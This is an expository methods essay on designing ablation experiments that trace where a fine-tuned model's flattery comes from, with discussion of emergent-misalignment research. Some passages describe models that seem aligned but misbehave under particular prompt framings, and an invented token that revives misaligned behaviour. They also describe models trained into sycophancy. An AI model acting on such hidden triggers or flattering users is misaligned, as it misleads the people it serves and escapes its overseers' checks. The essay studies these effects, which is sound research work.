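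The firm's filler is small enough to memorise. Each filler token, chosen uniformly from 50,000, contains about 15.6 bits of information, so 10,000 of them contain about 156,000 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates, from models trained on random sequences, that a model can store 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates only about 0.8 bits, using random labels. At the lower figure, the 524,000 parameters of the rank-64 adapter described earlier could hold about 420,000 bits, and that adapter serves only one of the model's many matrices. Neither estimate comes from adapters, but *Memorization for Good* (2023) reports that GPT-2 could memorise random orderings of bytes when training adjusted only 1,000 parameters.

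Memorisation of the filler probably depends more on how often the model sees it. With 1,000 free parameters, GPT-2 needed up to 1,000 epochs to memorise it. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained pretrained models on strings of random letters. For about the first eight epochs, Pythia-1B learned which letters occurred but could only guess their order. It then began to memorise the order, reaching 99% accuracy on strings drawn from 26 letters after 29 epochs. The same pattern appeared when the strings were part of ordinary text, but memorisation took longer.

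The firm's run has three epochs, so the model would probably learn the general character of the noise and memorise little of it. After cutting 900 dialogues, the firm would need 30 epochs to keep the same number of steps, and memorisation is a realistic concern in a run that long. Speicher and colleagues also found that, after the guessing stage, models memorised strings from larger alphabets faster. Uniform tokens may therefore be easier to memorise than random digits, even though they are harder to predict at first.

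Memorised filler can affect the rest of the response. In the same experiments, a model could often recall the next token from the few before it, provided the wider context had a similar mix of letters. Each response has its own 40 noise tokens, so if the filler is fixed, the model could use it to recall the refund sentence that follows. The model would then be less likely to learn a general rule about what comes at that point in a reply.

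Drawing new filler for every epoch prevents the model from memorising it. But the model then sees three different versions of every padded response, while the other 750 responses stay the same. This added variety could cause a difference between arms. The researcher should save the random seed so that others can repeat the run.

Noise that a model can't memorise may have little effect on how well it predicts ordinary text. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, pretrained GPT-2 models on data containing sequences of mostly uniform random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by only about 0.2% with 5% noise and about 1% with 20% noise. The loss on the noise fell very slowly. That fits the capacity estimates, since 5% of an 8-billion-token dataset is about 6 billion bits of noise, and a model with 124 million parameters could store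 less than half a billion bits.

Ru and colleagues explain the small effect by assuming that noise and ordinary text never share a context, so a model can treat the two separately. The assumption fails for random padding, because every padded response has ordinary text before and after the noise.

Noise in the loss can also make training unstable. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, counted how often the loss rose sharply during pretraining and did not recover. Overwriting tokens with noise caused fewer of these failures than inserting noise between them, which favours random padding. Noise from a small set of tokens caused more failures than noise from the whole vocabulary, whichever tokens the researchers chose. Random digits may therefore make training unstable even though their loss is low. In one setting, a 35-layer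 model failed in 15% of runs when 5% of its data was noise, the same share as in the firm's dataset. But that noise was the most harmful kind, inserted tokens from a set of five, and the models were trained from scratch at a much higher learning rate than fine-tuning normally uses.

### Noise as a regulariser

Random padding might improve a model's predictions on new text even if the target content had taught it nothing. Researchers have long used noise to get this improvement. *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) showed that noise in a model's input acts like smoothing, an older technique that mixes predictions for a specific context with more general word frequencies.

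Shin and Kim (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*. They trained 336-million-parameter models from scratch on ten small datasets. Several of these had 7.4 million tokens, which were repeated about 22 times during training. At every step, each input token had a 15% chance of being replaced by a uniformly random one. The targets stayed intact, so the models still learned to predict the original text.

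Without replacement, the loss on held-out text reached its minimum within the first eight epochs and then rose as the models overfitted. Shin and Kim call the rise from the minimum to the final loss the overfitting gap. Replacement reduced this gap from 2.46 nats to 1.60 on Korean web text. The reduction was between 35% and 40% across Korean web text, Japanese web text and Korean transcripts, and about 26% on source code and chess moves.

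Replacement improved the lowest loss reached during training much less than it improved the loss at the end. On Korean web text, the lowest loss was 4.91 without replacement and 4.85 with it, a difference within the variation between runs. Replacement reduced the lowest loss by 0.09 nats on Japanese web text and raised it by 0.06 on code, though the rise was not statistically significant. A researcher who stopped each run at its lowest loss would therefore see little of the improvement that appears at the end.

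Shin and Kim explain the pattern with a simple model in which each token depends only on the one before it. Let c be the preceding token as the model sees it, and let α be the probability that c is genuine. Let P be the true distribution of the next token after c, and π the overall frequencies of tokens in the dataset. The best prediction is then:

Q = αP + (1 − α)π

For example, suppose "policy" follows "refund" 90% of the time but makes up only 1% of all tokens. With α = 0.85, the best prediction for "policy" falls from 0.9 to about 0.77. This more cautious prediction hurts performance somewhat from the first epoch on. It helps later, when the model would otherwise have become too confident about details of the training text. Performance suffers more on predictable text, because its true distribution is furthest from the overall token frequencies.

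To test this, Shin and Kim generated artificial text with the same one-token dependence, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly. In two less predictable versions of the text, replacement reduced the rise in loss after the minimum by about 60% but did not lower the minimum. In the most predictable version, it did not reduce the rise, and it increased the minimum by 0.12 nats.

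The one real dataset that replacement harmed was also highly repetitive. It consisted of census records in JSON, and its final loss rose by 0.06 nats. It compressed further than the other nine datasets and 64 other collections of prose and code. One dataset isn't enough to establish how much repetition makes replacement harmful, but it is a reason for caution with fine-tuning data that repeatedly fills in the same template.

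Models memorised more of the artificial text with regularisation by replacement than without it, in all three versions of the text. In the most predictable version, the share of 50-token training passages that a model could reproduce exactly rose from 69% without replacement to 90% with it. Noise in a response therefore may not keep a model from learning the remaining text word for word.

Chen and colleagues found a larger drop in the minimum loss. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens of English and also changed only the inputs. The lowest loss was 4.015 without noise, 3.910 with 15% of tokens replaced by a placeholder, and 3.841 with 15% replaced by random tokens. Model size may explain much of the difference between the studies. When Shin and Kim repeated their Korean web experiment with 134 million parameters, replacement lowered the minimum loss by 0.15 nats,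 close to Chen and colleagues' 0.17.

Chen and colleagues suggest that random tokens worked better than the placeholder because they look plausible, so the model has to use the context to identify the wrong ones. This explanation is doubtful for tokens drawn uniformly at random, most of which are implausible. In the datasets of Shin and Kim, between 34% and 99.7% of random draws produced a token that never occurred in the original text, so a model could recognise it as noise. Uniform tokens may often act more like a varied placeholder than a misleading word.

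The length of the run matters most for the firm. Replacement raised the minimum loss by 0.06 nats on both Korean and Japanese web text in two-epoch runs. It made almost no difference at four epochs, and at eight it lowered the minimum by 0.17 nats on Korean and 0.10 on Japanese. If fine-tuning behaves similarly, the firm's three epochs would be too few for noise to help much, though pretrained models may overfit sooner on 1,000 dialogues. The firm's padding also differs from the noise in these studies because it fills whole passages in a quarter of the responses and leaves the rest clean.

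### The text after the filler

Noise also affects the 80 tokens that follow it, whether or not the loss includes the noise. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* reports that after 32 random tokens, the loss on the first token of the resumed human text was 6.4 nats higher than after the original passage. When a language model had written the 32 tokens instead, the increase was between 8.7 and 9.6 nats. Fluent filler makes a continuation of the filler more likely, and the original text doesn't match that continuation.

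The better filler may therefore depend on the loss mask. When GPT-2-medium read the replaced stretches and learned to produce them, random tokens raised its loss on clean text by 0.025 to 0.028 nats, and machine-written text raised it by 0.009 to 0.018. As noted earlier, that order reverses when models only read the replacements. These results would favour text swapped in from an unrelated dialogue if the loss includes the filler, and random tokens if it doesn't. However, the models in this comparison were trained from scratch, and the machine-written text continued the passage before it, which text from an unrelated dialogue would not do.

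Even with the loss masked on the filler, the model still reads the filler as context. In another of the experiments, a small language model replaced a tenth of the tokens with plausible but wrong words. Masking the loss at those positions undid none of the damage. Adding a learned signal that marked the same positions as unreliable undid about 40% of it, although the wrong words stayed in both the text and the loss. Masking would probably help more with uniform noise, which does more harm as a training target than as context.

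For the flattery experiment, uniform noise is probably the safest choice, redrawn for every epoch and masked from the loss. The model then can't learn to write the noise or memorise it, and it can learn to recognise most of it as noise. But the 250 padded responses still train the model to write about a refund after 40 tokens of gibberish, which will never happen with a customer.

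## What comparing the two edits can show, and how to set it up

Removal shortens the responses and random padding doesn't, so making both edits to the same passages gives some evidence about whether meaning or length mattered. But these two edits are rarely enough, because padding also adds noise.

### Six arms

| Arm | Practice at writing the compliments | Chance to read them | Length and position | Added noise |
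|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | Yes | Yes | Original | None |
| Loss masking | No | Yes | Original | None |
| Padding, read only (mₜ = 0) | No | No | Original | Read |
| Padding, trained on (mₜ = 1) | No | No | Original | Read and written |
| Removal | No | No | 40 tokens shorter | None |
| Random-removal control | Yes | Yes | 40 tokens shorter | None |

Here the random-removal control keeps every compliment and cuts 40 other tokens, such as those at positions 121 to 160, from each of the same 250 responses. This shortens the responses as much as removing the compliments does and creates the same number of abrupt joins.

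Suppose each change in the table raises or lowers the flattery rate by a fixed amount. The difference between two arms then comes only from the changes they don't share. The following rates are invented: 30% for full data, 20% for loss masking, 16% for read-only padding, 13% for padding trained on, 12% for removal and 28% for the random-removal control.

| Comparison | What the difference contains | Points |
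|---|---|---|
| Full data − loss masking | Writing compliments | 10 |
| Padding trained on − padding read only | Writing noise | −3 |
| Loss masking − padding read only | Reading compliments, minus reading noise | 4 |
| Padding read only − removal | Length, plus reading noise | 4 |
| Full data − random-removal control | Length, plus the other content cut | 2 |
| Random-removal control − removal | Writing and reading compliments, minus the other content cut | 16 |

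Only the top two comparisons isolate a single cause. The others mix two or more causes, which the researcher can separate by assuming that the other 40 tokens had no effect on flattery. Length then accounts for 2 points. Read-only padding and removal differ by 4 points, so reading noise accounts for the remaining 2, and reading compliments must account for 6. Writing compliments (10 points), reading them (6) and length (2) add up to the 18-point difference between full data and removal.

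Without the control, the researcher could not separate the effect of length from the effect of noise. Masking can also give the remaining tokens more weight, which would skew the comparison between full data and loss masking. Dividing every response's loss by 200 in all arms prevents this.

The control cuts as many tokens as removal, but it may not disturb the model as much. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) shows this problem in an experiment on a model's activations. Deleting the activation pattern linked to a false answer changed 22 of 25 replies and corrected 11. Deleting a random pattern of equal size changed only 7 and corrected none. The researchers therefore also deleted the pattern linked to the true answer, which changed 12 replies and corrected none. This is a better control, although it still changed far fewer replies than deleting the false-answer pattern did.

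Tokens also differ in importance. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) limited which tokens of a prompt a model could use. For the same number of tokens, results were better with template words and common function words than with a random selection, and worse with content words. A control that cuts scattered function words could therefore do more damage than removing a compliment, so a fairer control is to cut a complete sentence about as long as the compliment.

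### When flattery disappears only under removal

Suppose flattery is at 5% before fine-tuning and 30% after fine-tuning on the full data. Removal brings it down to 6%, while read-only padding leaves it at 29%. These rates are also invented. The obvious argument runs as follows:

- Flattery disappears when the researcher removes the passage.
- Flattery persists when random padding replaces the passage.
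- Therefore the passage's length or position caused the flattery, and its meaning did not.

The removal result shows that something the cut changed was necessary for the flattery, whether the compliments, the length or the text around the join. The researcher first has to rule out that the model lost ability in general or that its replies became too short to fit a compliment.

The padding result shows that flattery can arise without the compliments. It supports the conclusion only if padding restored what removal had taken away, and the filler might instead have caused the flattery itself. Apparently harmless fine-tuning data can change a model in unexpected ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of training on ordinary human-written data.

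Random material isn't always neutral either. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick which of two summaries they had written. In one version of the data, the researchers assigned the "correct" answer at random. Training on this version, before or after training on data that causes emergent misalignment, made two open models more misaligned than training on the harmful data alone. OpenAI's safety checks blocked the corresponding GPT-4.1 models. Random answers differ from noise in the middle of a reply, but the result is a reason to test whether the filler itself affects the model.

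The firm could do this with the 750 dialogues that never contained flattery. It would train one model on them as they are and another on the same dialogues with 40 noise tokens inserted into 250 of them. If the second model flatters more than it did before fine-tuning and the first doesn't, the noise is causing flattery and the argument fails.

A carrier elsewhere in the data, such as a warm tone in the other 160 tokens, is present in both edited arms. If it could produce flattery by itself, flattery would have persisted under removal too. It could explain the difference between the arms only if it worked better in longer responses, or if one edit left more of it in place. The latter could happen if the removal cut "And may I say, what a sharp eye you have!" while the padding replaced only the words after the comma. To avoid this, both edits should cover exactly the same tokens.

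The most serious problem is that meaning and length may interact. If either is enough to produce flattery, the behaviour would disappear only when the researcher took away both. Of the two edits, only removal does this, so the invented rates fit this explanation just as well. The random-removal control can distinguish the two explanations because it keeps the compliments but shortens the responses.

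| | Compliments present | Compliments absent |
|---|---|---|
| Original length | Full data: 30% | Random padding: 29% |
| 40 tokens shorter | Random-removal control: 7% or 30% | Removal: 6% |

If the control comes out at 7%, shortening the responses eliminates the flattery even though the compliments are still there, and the argument holds. If it comes out at 30%, the compliments are enough by themselves, and "not its meaning" is false. The size of the interaction is:

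interaction = full data − random padding − random-removal control + removal

This gives 30 − 29 − 7 + 6 = 0 points in the first case and 30 − 29 − 30 + 6 = −23 in the second. Removal and padding together therefore can't establish the conclusion, even if their results are clear.

Effects also don't add up when a behaviour appears only above a threshold. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of incorrect answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of answers were incorrect for health, but only at 75% for code. So removing half of the target content could change nothing in one dataset and eliminate the behaviour in another.

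When the answers in two datasets differ in length, an effect of length can be mistaken for an effect of meaning. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment after only 40 examples, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could make the model misaligned again. This doesn't prove that length alone was responsible, because it is hard to change an answer's length without changing any of its content.

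Another removal experiment still needs a comparison run with random padding in place of the removed text. Qwen2.5-32B's chat template adds a default system prompt (an instruction before the dialogue) that identifies the model as Qwen. *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment*, a post from March 2026, reports that leaving this prompt out of the fine-tuning data greatly reduced misalignment, even though the prompt was present during testing. The post attributes the reduction to the model's identity.

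One commenter replied that any text common to training and testing might have done the same, and suggested four replacements: a similar prompt with no identity, one with a different identity, one that only asks for a helpful assistant, and a paraphrase of the original. The post's author had not tested them, but expected the prompt's meaning to matter little and thought that even gibberish might work if earlier training had used it consistently. Another commenter questioned whether the reduction was statistically significant, and reported misalignment in the same model after training with an empty system prompt.

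### The other three patterns

The table gives invented flattery rates for all four patterns. The full-data rate is 30% and the rate before fine-tuning is 5% in each.

| Removal | Random padding | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 29% | Length or position caused the flattery |
| 6% | 7% | The compliments caused it |
| 29% | 28% | Something else in the data caused it |
| 28% | 7% | The noise suppressed it |

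If flattery disappears under both edits, the compliments were probably necessary. Other carriers may have contributed, but they weren't enough on their own. However, each edit might have reduced flattery for a different reason, removal by shortening the responses and padding by making the model less able to write a compliment. A second filler and a test of general ability would help rule this out. The compliments might also work only in long responses, which the random-removal control would reveal.

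Random tokens remove the passage's vocabulary and fluency along with its meaning, so even a clear result of this kind doesn't show that meaning was responsible. The researcher needs a filler that differs from the passage in meaning but in little else. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) compared system prompts this way. An inoculation prompt describes an unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, so that the model shows less of it when the prompt is absent. A prompt that mentioned insecure code reduced emergent misalignment, but a very similar placebo, "You are a model that writes code for users", did not, and neither did an irrelevant string. For the firm, a comparable filler would be a friendly sentence of the same length that praises the product instead of the customer.

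If flattery persists under both edits, the usual reason is that something else in the data teaches it or that the researcher missed some compliments. The filler is an unlikely explanation, since it could account for only one of the two results. The compliments may still be enough to teach flattery, even if a warm tone could produce the same behaviour once they are gone. To find out, the firm could insert the compliments into 250 of the dialogues that have neither compliments nor a warm tone and see whether flattery rises.

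The behaviour score may also miss something the model has learned. In the mixtures Wang and colleagues tested, an internal feature linked to toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero.

The last pattern, in which flattery falls only under padding, usually reflects the noise more than the loss of the compliments. The noise may have damaged the model's writing, or it may have disrupted a carrier in the 80 tokens after the filler. Comparing the two padding arms shows whether training on the noise made the difference. Alternatively, removing the compliments may have reduced flattery while the shorter responses increased it. In that case, flattery in the random-removal control would be well above 30%.

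A placeholder can produce this pattern in another way. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models to associate misaligned behaviour with an invented special token. System prompts containing the token brought the behaviour back, often even when they negated the instruction. The models had learned to respond more to the token than to the prompt's meaning, although the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds. If the firm's placeholder always appears in warm responses, the model may likewise learn to be warm only after the placeholder. Starting some test replies with the placeholder would check for this.

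Real results will often fall between these patterns, for example 18% under removal and 22% under padding. The researcher should then report the size of each difference and its uncertainty instead of choosing the nearest pattern.

### The realignment dispute

In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues (June 2025) reported that training on optimistic writing about AI could reverse emergent misalignment. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on dangerous medical advice, which made it misaligned. They then trained it for four epochs on 1,600 questions and answers based on six blog posts by AI optimists. Misalignment and factual errors both returned to about their original levels. They based the experiment on the idea that alignment might be self-fulfilling, so that a model trained on positive accounts of AI would behave more like the AI in those accounts.

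A commenter objected that the experiment lacked an ablation. Fine-tuning on general text unrelated to AI might have had the same effect through catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. The post's own list of open questions includes how far the effect is unique to the optimistic data. As of June 2026, the authors had not replied beneath the comment.

The objection is that Tennant and colleagues did not include an arm trained on unrelated text of the same length, which is a form of swapped content. Here the behaviour is the realignment and the target content is the optimism. They compared the realigned model with a misaligned one that had received no further training, which removed the optimism together with all 6,400 training examples the model saw over four epochs. The missing arm would have kept the training and removed only the optimism.

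Other researchers have since trained misaligned models on several kinds of unrelated data. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice, which reduced misalignment to 0.5%. Tagade and colleagues trained misaligned GPT-4.1 models on 2,000 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, a standard test, and found that this worked about as well as correct financial or medical advice. Average misalignment fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08 across the treatments, compared with 0.03 in the original model. They repeated the experiment with five seeds.

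Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this more systematically. They combined three topics with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising, to make twelve datasets. Training on good answers from almost any of these datasets reduced misalignment to near zero, whichever task had caused it.

The commenter was therefore right that realignment doesn't require optimistic text about AI, at least in these models. The proposed explanation, that any further training makes a model forget its misalignment, is less certain. All of this data contained correct or helpful answers, and some results suggest that the content of the answers matters. In the March 2026 post on self-recognition, training Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B to pick their own summary out of two reduced misalignment. A control with the same format and the same 2,000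 examples trained them to pick the longer summary instead. This barely changed misalignment, and training on random answers made it worse.

That control can't be used for GPT-4.1, since the model's own summaries were consistently the longer ones. The post's evidence is also limited because it relied mainly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that partly measures knowledge. A later paper by Tagade and colleagues used four measures. In it, correct advice realigned both open models best, while MMLU worked less well than self-recognition on Seed-OSS-36B. Unrelated data can clearly realign a model, but how much depends on the data and the model.

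Nobody seems to have run the missing comparison on the original Llama model. A good version would test the optimistic answers against equally long, helpful answers on another subject, and against pessimistic answers about AI. If the answers on the other subject worked as well, the optimism would be unnecessary. The pessimistic answers would show whether the attitude towards AI mattered when the subject stayed the same.

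The researcher would also have to measure more than the main score, because two kinds of training can look equally effective on one test and leave different amounts of the original behaviour behind. Wang and colleagues found that retraining on secure code and on health advice both nearly eliminated general misalignment, but the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

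### Setting up the experiment

The researcher should write down a rule for what counts as target content before training begins. For the firm, the target might be any sentence that praises the customer's character or abilities, but not one that only thanks the customer. Two people can apply the rule independently to a sample of the dialogues and settle any disagreements before anyone trains a model. Changing the rule after seeing the results is risky, because a researcher who keeps removing more text until flattery falls will eventually remove something that matters for another reason. The researcher should also fix the main comparison and the number of runs in advance.

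The next step is to look for compliments that the rule missed. A sentence encoder makes this fairly quick. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Askin and colleagues used one to remove near paraphrases from their prompts. The firm could use one to compare every remaining sentence with the 250 passages, then have someone read the closest matches. An indirect compliment such as "Few people would have spotted that" may not score as similar, so a random sample of the other sentences is worth reading too.

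All arms should start from the same model and use the same number of training steps, the same order of examples and the same method of averaging the loss.

One filler isn't enough, because the result may depend on what replaced the passage. Researchers who ablate parts of a model must also choose a replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares six ways of replacing a component's activations, including zeros, an average value and values taken from another input. For training data, uniform noise and swapped content are useful together because they fail in different ways. If flattery stays at 29% with noise but falls to 8% with sentences about opening hours, length alone can't explain the 29%.

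Each kind of filler should have its own arm, because a mixed arm can't show which kind produced an effect. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mixed four kinds of system prompt in a single fine-tuning run, including neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negations. Only the examples without the unwanted behaviour got these prompts, and copies of the same example could get different ones. The examples that showed the behaviour all kept one fixed prompt. This mix suits the paper's aim of confining the behaviour to the fixed prompt. Varying the filler within each arm is still useful, because a model is less likely to treat filler as a cue if it keeps changing.

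Measuring the behaviour requires prompts that give the model an opportunity to show it. Askin and colleagues used 240 test prompts covering 29 subject areas and four tasks. Misalignment spread more readily to new subjects than to new tasks, and it was more common on prompts that allowed a plausible harmful answer. A model has little opportunity to flatter when asked to convert kilometres into miles, so a test made up of such requests would underestimate flattery in every arm.

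Some of the prompts should resemble the training data. *Conditional misalignment* tested models trained on insecure code that the training prompts had presented as teaching material. The models seemed aligned on ordinary questions but became misaligned when a question had a similar educational framing. Control models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment in either setting. Qureshi, summarising an interview about this research, describes a model trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal ones, which misbehaved whenever a prompt mentioned the sea. The firm should therefore test flattery both in customer-service conversations and elsewhere, and report the two rates separately.

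If another language model scores the replies, people should check a sample of its scores without knowing which arm each reply came from. The researcher should also measure accuracy, coherence and reply length in every arm. Measuring one behaviour isn't enough, because fine-tuning can affect some behaviours and not others. Schreiber and Goldstein found that fine-tuning did some harm in 15 cases, but only 5 of these showed both emergent misalignment and reduced truthfulness.

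A large edit can also affect general performance. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested several data edits in a single pretraining run. Changing 0.1% of the training tokens had clear effects on the targeted tests, and changing 5% slightly worsened the model's predictions on held-out text. Flattery also makes up 5% of the firm's data.

### How many runs

The number of runs depends on how much the flattery rate varies between seeds. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs of the same arm, and δ the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. With n runs in each of two arms, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting δ at the usual 5% significance level, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.80σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives:

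n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ² runs per arm

If σ is 3 percentage points and δ is 5, then n = 15.7 × 9/25 ≈ 5.7, or six runs per arm. The formula treats σ as known, but the researcher has to estimate it from the same few runs. Correcting for this raises the number to seven runs per arm, or 42 runs for all six arms. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take about four times as many.

Published experiments often use fewer seeds. Tagade and colleagues used five per arm. Tennant and colleagues reported a single seed for their GPT-4o experiment and noted that the original study of emergent misalignment had used ten.

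Scoring too few test replies adds more variation to the measured flattery rate. If the true rate is 30% and the researcher scores 240 independent replies per model, chance gives the measured rate a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/240), or about 3 points. Combined with a seed deviation of 3 points, this roughly doubles the number of runs needed. With 2,000 replies, the standard deviation from chance falls to about 1 point. Generating replies usually takes much less compute than training another model, so it makes sense to add replies before adding training runs. Repeated replies to the same prompt aren't fully independent, so the extra replies should come from new prompts where possible.

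Interactions take more runs to measure because the calculation uses four averages instead of two. The number of runs per arm doubles to about 31.4σ²/δ², or 12 for a 5-point interaction. The 23-point interaction in the earlier example would be obvious with far fewer.

The argument about length also requires almost no difference between full data and padding, which a statistically insignificant result doesn't establish. With seven runs per arm and a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for a difference extends about 3.5 points either way. If the measured flattery rates were 30% with full data and 29% with padding, padding could still have reduced flattery by as much as 4.5 points. The researcher should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none, and add runs until the interval is narrow enough to fit within that limit in both directions.

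## Deleted, inserted and swapped steps in reasoning traces

Researchers have come closest to testing removal and random padding side by side in studies of reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Traces suit the comparison because they divide into steps that a researcher can cut or replace, and the final answer is easy to grade. Researchers in these studies want to learn what a model needs from its training data to acquire a useful skill, whereas the firm wants to know where an unwanted habit came from.

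### Nine edits to the same traces

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general chat model, on 4,618 correct responses from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, to maths problems. Each response contained a block of thoughts, with false starts and checks, followed by a tidy worked solution. Another language model split the thoughts into steps at each backtrack, check or other change of direction. The researchers then deleted, inserted or shuffled 33%, 67% or 100% of the steps, left the worked solutions unchanged, and trained the chat model on each edited dataset.

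For "insertion", the researchers replaced the chosen steps with steps drawn at random from correct traces for other problems, so a step about combinatorics might appear in the middle of a geometry problem. Because the new steps replace old ones rather than adding to them, the trace stays roughly the same length. Insertion is therefore a padding edit with swapped content as the filler, and the model learns to write the filler as well as read it.

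The table gives average accuracy on four maths tests. The model trained on intact traces scored 66.3.

| Share of steps edited | Deleted | Inserted | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 62.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 67% | 53.5 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| 100% | 49.5 | 44.5 | 56.1 |

The paper gives the chat model's average before fine-tuning as 56.7, but this appears to be a mistake. The model's scores on the four tests were 84.8, 16.7, 67.5 and 47.6, which average 54.2, and the paper uses 54.2 elsewhere. Measured from 54.2, fine-tuning on intact traces raised the average by about 12 points. Deleting two-thirds of the steps eliminated the gain, and replacing all of them left the model about 10 points worse than before fine-tuning.

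Small differences in the table mean little. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 points. At an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/30), or about 9 points. AMC 2023 has 40 problems. These two tests alone give the four-test average a standard error of nearly 3 points, before counting any variation between training runs. Comparisons between arms may be somewhat more precise because every model answered the same problems, but each arm has only one reported result.

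At 33%, insertion seems to do better than deletion by 1.4 points. The whole lead comes from AIME, where the model trained with insertion solved ten problems and the one trained with deletion solved seven. Deletion did slightly better on each of the other three tests. At 100%, insertion scored lower on all four tests, which is better evidence that insertion does more harm than deletion.

### Did shorter traces cause the loss?

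A model can write long replies and still score poorly, so shorter replies are probably not the only reason that deleting steps from the traces lowers accuracy. On AIME, the model trained on intact traces wrote an average of 13,088 tokens per problem. Deleting 67% of the steps reduced the average to 6,798, and the model solved eight problems. Replacing 67% of the steps left the average at 12,864, but the model solved only six.

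In the terms used for the flattery experiment, the skill disappears under both removal and padding, which suggests that the missing steps caused the loss. But the two edits may have hurt the model in different ways. After training with every step deleted, the model wrote an average of 620 tokens on AIME, down from 825 before fine-tuning. It had learned to go straight to a tidy solution, and its average score fell nearly 5 points below the starting level. Training the chat model on short solutions from another source had a similar effect, leaving it with an average score of only 43.8, even though nothing had been cut from those solutions. Part of the loss under full deletion therefore probably comes from training on short answers.

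The model trained on traces with inserted steps still wrote long replies, but they were no longer coherent. Li and colleagues describe replies in which the model proposed "a different approach" without having tried a first one, or announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". It had learned from the inserted steps to change the subject. Training another model with the same steps masked from the loss would show how much of the incoherence came from this, because that model would read the steps without being trained to produce them.

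The researchers chose the steps at random, so their deletion results can serve as controls for other work. Deleting a random third of the steps lowered average accuracy by 4 points. If someone deleted all the self-checking steps from a similar dataset, about a third of the total, and average accuracy also fell by 4 points, that would be no evidence that self-checking matters more than anything else in the trace.

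### Structure and content

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps matters very little. By structure they mean the order of the steps and the logical links between them. The evidence for the second half of the claim comes from another set of edits, which kept the steps in place and changed what they contained:

| Edit to the content | Average accuracy |
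|---|---|
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 20%, 50% or 100% of reasoning keywords removed | 62.3, 65.9, 63.0 |
| 20%, 50% or 70% of digits replaced at random | 64.5, 64.2, 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |

The keywords were expressions such as "wait" and "alternatively". Removing a fifth of them apparently did more harm than removing them all, which is hard to explain except by chance. The gap between those two scores is therefore a rough guide to how much scores can differ by chance. Most of the other content edits led to scores within about 4 points of the score for intact traces, so they may have done a little harm or none.

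The paper's introduction illustrates the contrast with AIME results. Replacing half the digits lowered accuracy by 3.3 points (one problem), and shuffling 67% of the steps lowered it by 13.3 points (four problems). Larger tests provide better evidence for the contrast. On MATH500's 500 problems, accuracy was 89.2% with intact traces, 87.6% with half the digits replaced and 82.0% with 67% of the steps shuffled.

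However, the last row of the table doesn't fit the conclusion. Random digits are content, and replacing all of them destroyed almost everything the model could do. A short calculation suggests why the collapse came so suddenly. Let c be the share of digits that the researchers replaced. A random digit matches the original a tenth of the time, so the chance that a digit in the edited trace is still correct is:

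P(correct digit) = (1 − c) + c/10 = 1 − 0.9c

When 70% of digits are replaced at random (c = 0.7), the correct digit appears 37% of the time and each of the nine wrong digits 7% of the time. A model that learned these proportions exactly would rate the correct digit more than five times as likely as any other, and would calculate correctly if it always wrote the most probable digit. The random errors average out in this way at any c below 1. At c = 1, all ten digits are equally likely and the trace contains no information about which one is right. This calculation is simplified, because the digits the model reads in earlier steps are also corrupted, but it shows that replacing 70% of digits is a much milder edit than it sounds.

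The same is true of traces that reach a wrong answer. A long trace can contain a mistake in one line and be sound everywhere else, so these traces may have had nearly as much correct reasoning as the others.

The collapse also doesn't measure what the model learned from correct digits. Training on intact traces added only 12 points, while training on random digits left the model more than 50 points below its starting level. The model was already good at arithmetic, and the fine-tuning taught it to write random digits in place of numbers. If the final answers were randomized too, it was also trained to answer randomly. Masking the digits from the loss, or replacing each one with a fixed symbol, would be a fairer test of whether the model needs them.

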